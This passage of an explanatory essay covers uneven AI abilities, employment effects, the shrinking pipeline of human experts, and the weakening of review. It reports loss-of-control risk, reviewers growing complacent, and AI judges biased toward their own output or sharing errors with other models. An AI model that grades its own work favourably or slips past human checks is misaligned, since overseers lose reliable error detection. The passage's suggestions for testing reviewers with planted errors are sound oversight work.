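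For this reason, Morris and colleagues want testers to watch a model's weakest relevant abilities as well as its most impressive ones. They suggest that a very uneven model may pose less risk of loss of control, because it depends on people to fill its gaps. The same model could be more prone to accidents if it pursues a narrow goal with great skill but lacks the common sense to foresee the consequences. There is little evidence yet for either possibility, so they call for research on both. Companies can sometimes close a model's gaps within months, which makes those gaps a poor long-term safeguard.

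Testing for these risks may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

### What unevenness means for jobs

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that AI with uneven abilities is more likely to complement workers than AI with more even abilities, because people remain valuable wherever the model is weak. They suggest that more even AI might have little effect on a job until it became cheaper than a person, and then replace people quickly.

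Even if they are right, a model that complements workers can reduce employment. Suppose a model does nine tenths of a job almost instantly and a person does the rest. Each worker can then produce up to ten times as much. If customers want ten times as much, everyone keeps their job, but if they want the same amount as before, the firm needs only one worker in ten.

Mitchell gives another reason to be careful with forecasts: a job is more than a list of separate tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell writes, AI has replaced no radiologists and there is a serious shortage of them. This failed forecast shows the danger of inferring what will happen to a whole job from tests of one part of it, though it doesn't show that the next forecast will fail.

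The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to whole jobs. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's work. In the first round, in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale AI, which helped to develop the index, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions weren't good enough for a client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more of the projects.

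How much warning workers get depends partly on how AI improves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, contrasts a crashing wave, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks that had seemed out of reach, with a rising tide, in which it improves gradually across many tasks. But gradual improvement can also affect workers suddenly if employers have a fixed standard. At Epoch, for example, a person still has to fix a chart that meets 90% of the requirements, but not one that meets them all.

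### Who will catch the errors

If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would now have fewer people able to read scans and fewer able to tell when an AI system had misread one. Other professions could make the same mistake without anyone advising it. Beginners usually learn on simpler work, which is often the work that models do well, so a firm can save money by hiring fewer beginners. Years later, it will have fewer experts to check what the models produce.

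Such a shortage would appear slowly. Suppose a profession has 300 experts whose ages are spread evenly over a 30-year career, so that ten retire each year and ten newcomers replace them. If firms start to train only five a year, the profession will still have 275 experts after five years, a small enough drop to overlook. After 30 years it will have 150. Firms that notice the problem late can't correct it quickly, because new experts take years to train.

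It's less clear whether AI also weakens the skills of the beginners who remain. The consultants who coded with ChatGPT didn't seem to have learned to code, but the IT apprentices who used AI understood their work at least as well as the others. The patent trial had too few juniors to tell. None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens over a career.

Experts can also lose the habit of checking. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a model do one thing brilliantly may overestimate how well it does everything else. As models improve, reviewers find fewer errors and have less reason to stay alert. If one draft in 50 contains a serious mistake, a reviewer who approves every draft without reading it will look right 98% of the time.

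Automated checking works well when an ordinary program can verify a proof or run a test, but having another model judge quality is riskier. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more so. A model from a different company avoids that bias but may make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two companies both failed a task that involved company policies, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells services to AI developers, so it has an interest in the problem, but the finding agrees with earlier evidence that models tend to get the same questions wrong.

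Organisations can test whether their reviewers still catch mistakes by planting known errors in some of the drafts and counting how many get through. These can include errors of judgment, such as a flawed set-up presented as a finding. Giving the same drafts to beginners, experts and a second model will also show which checks still need an expert, and so how many people the organisation has to keep training.
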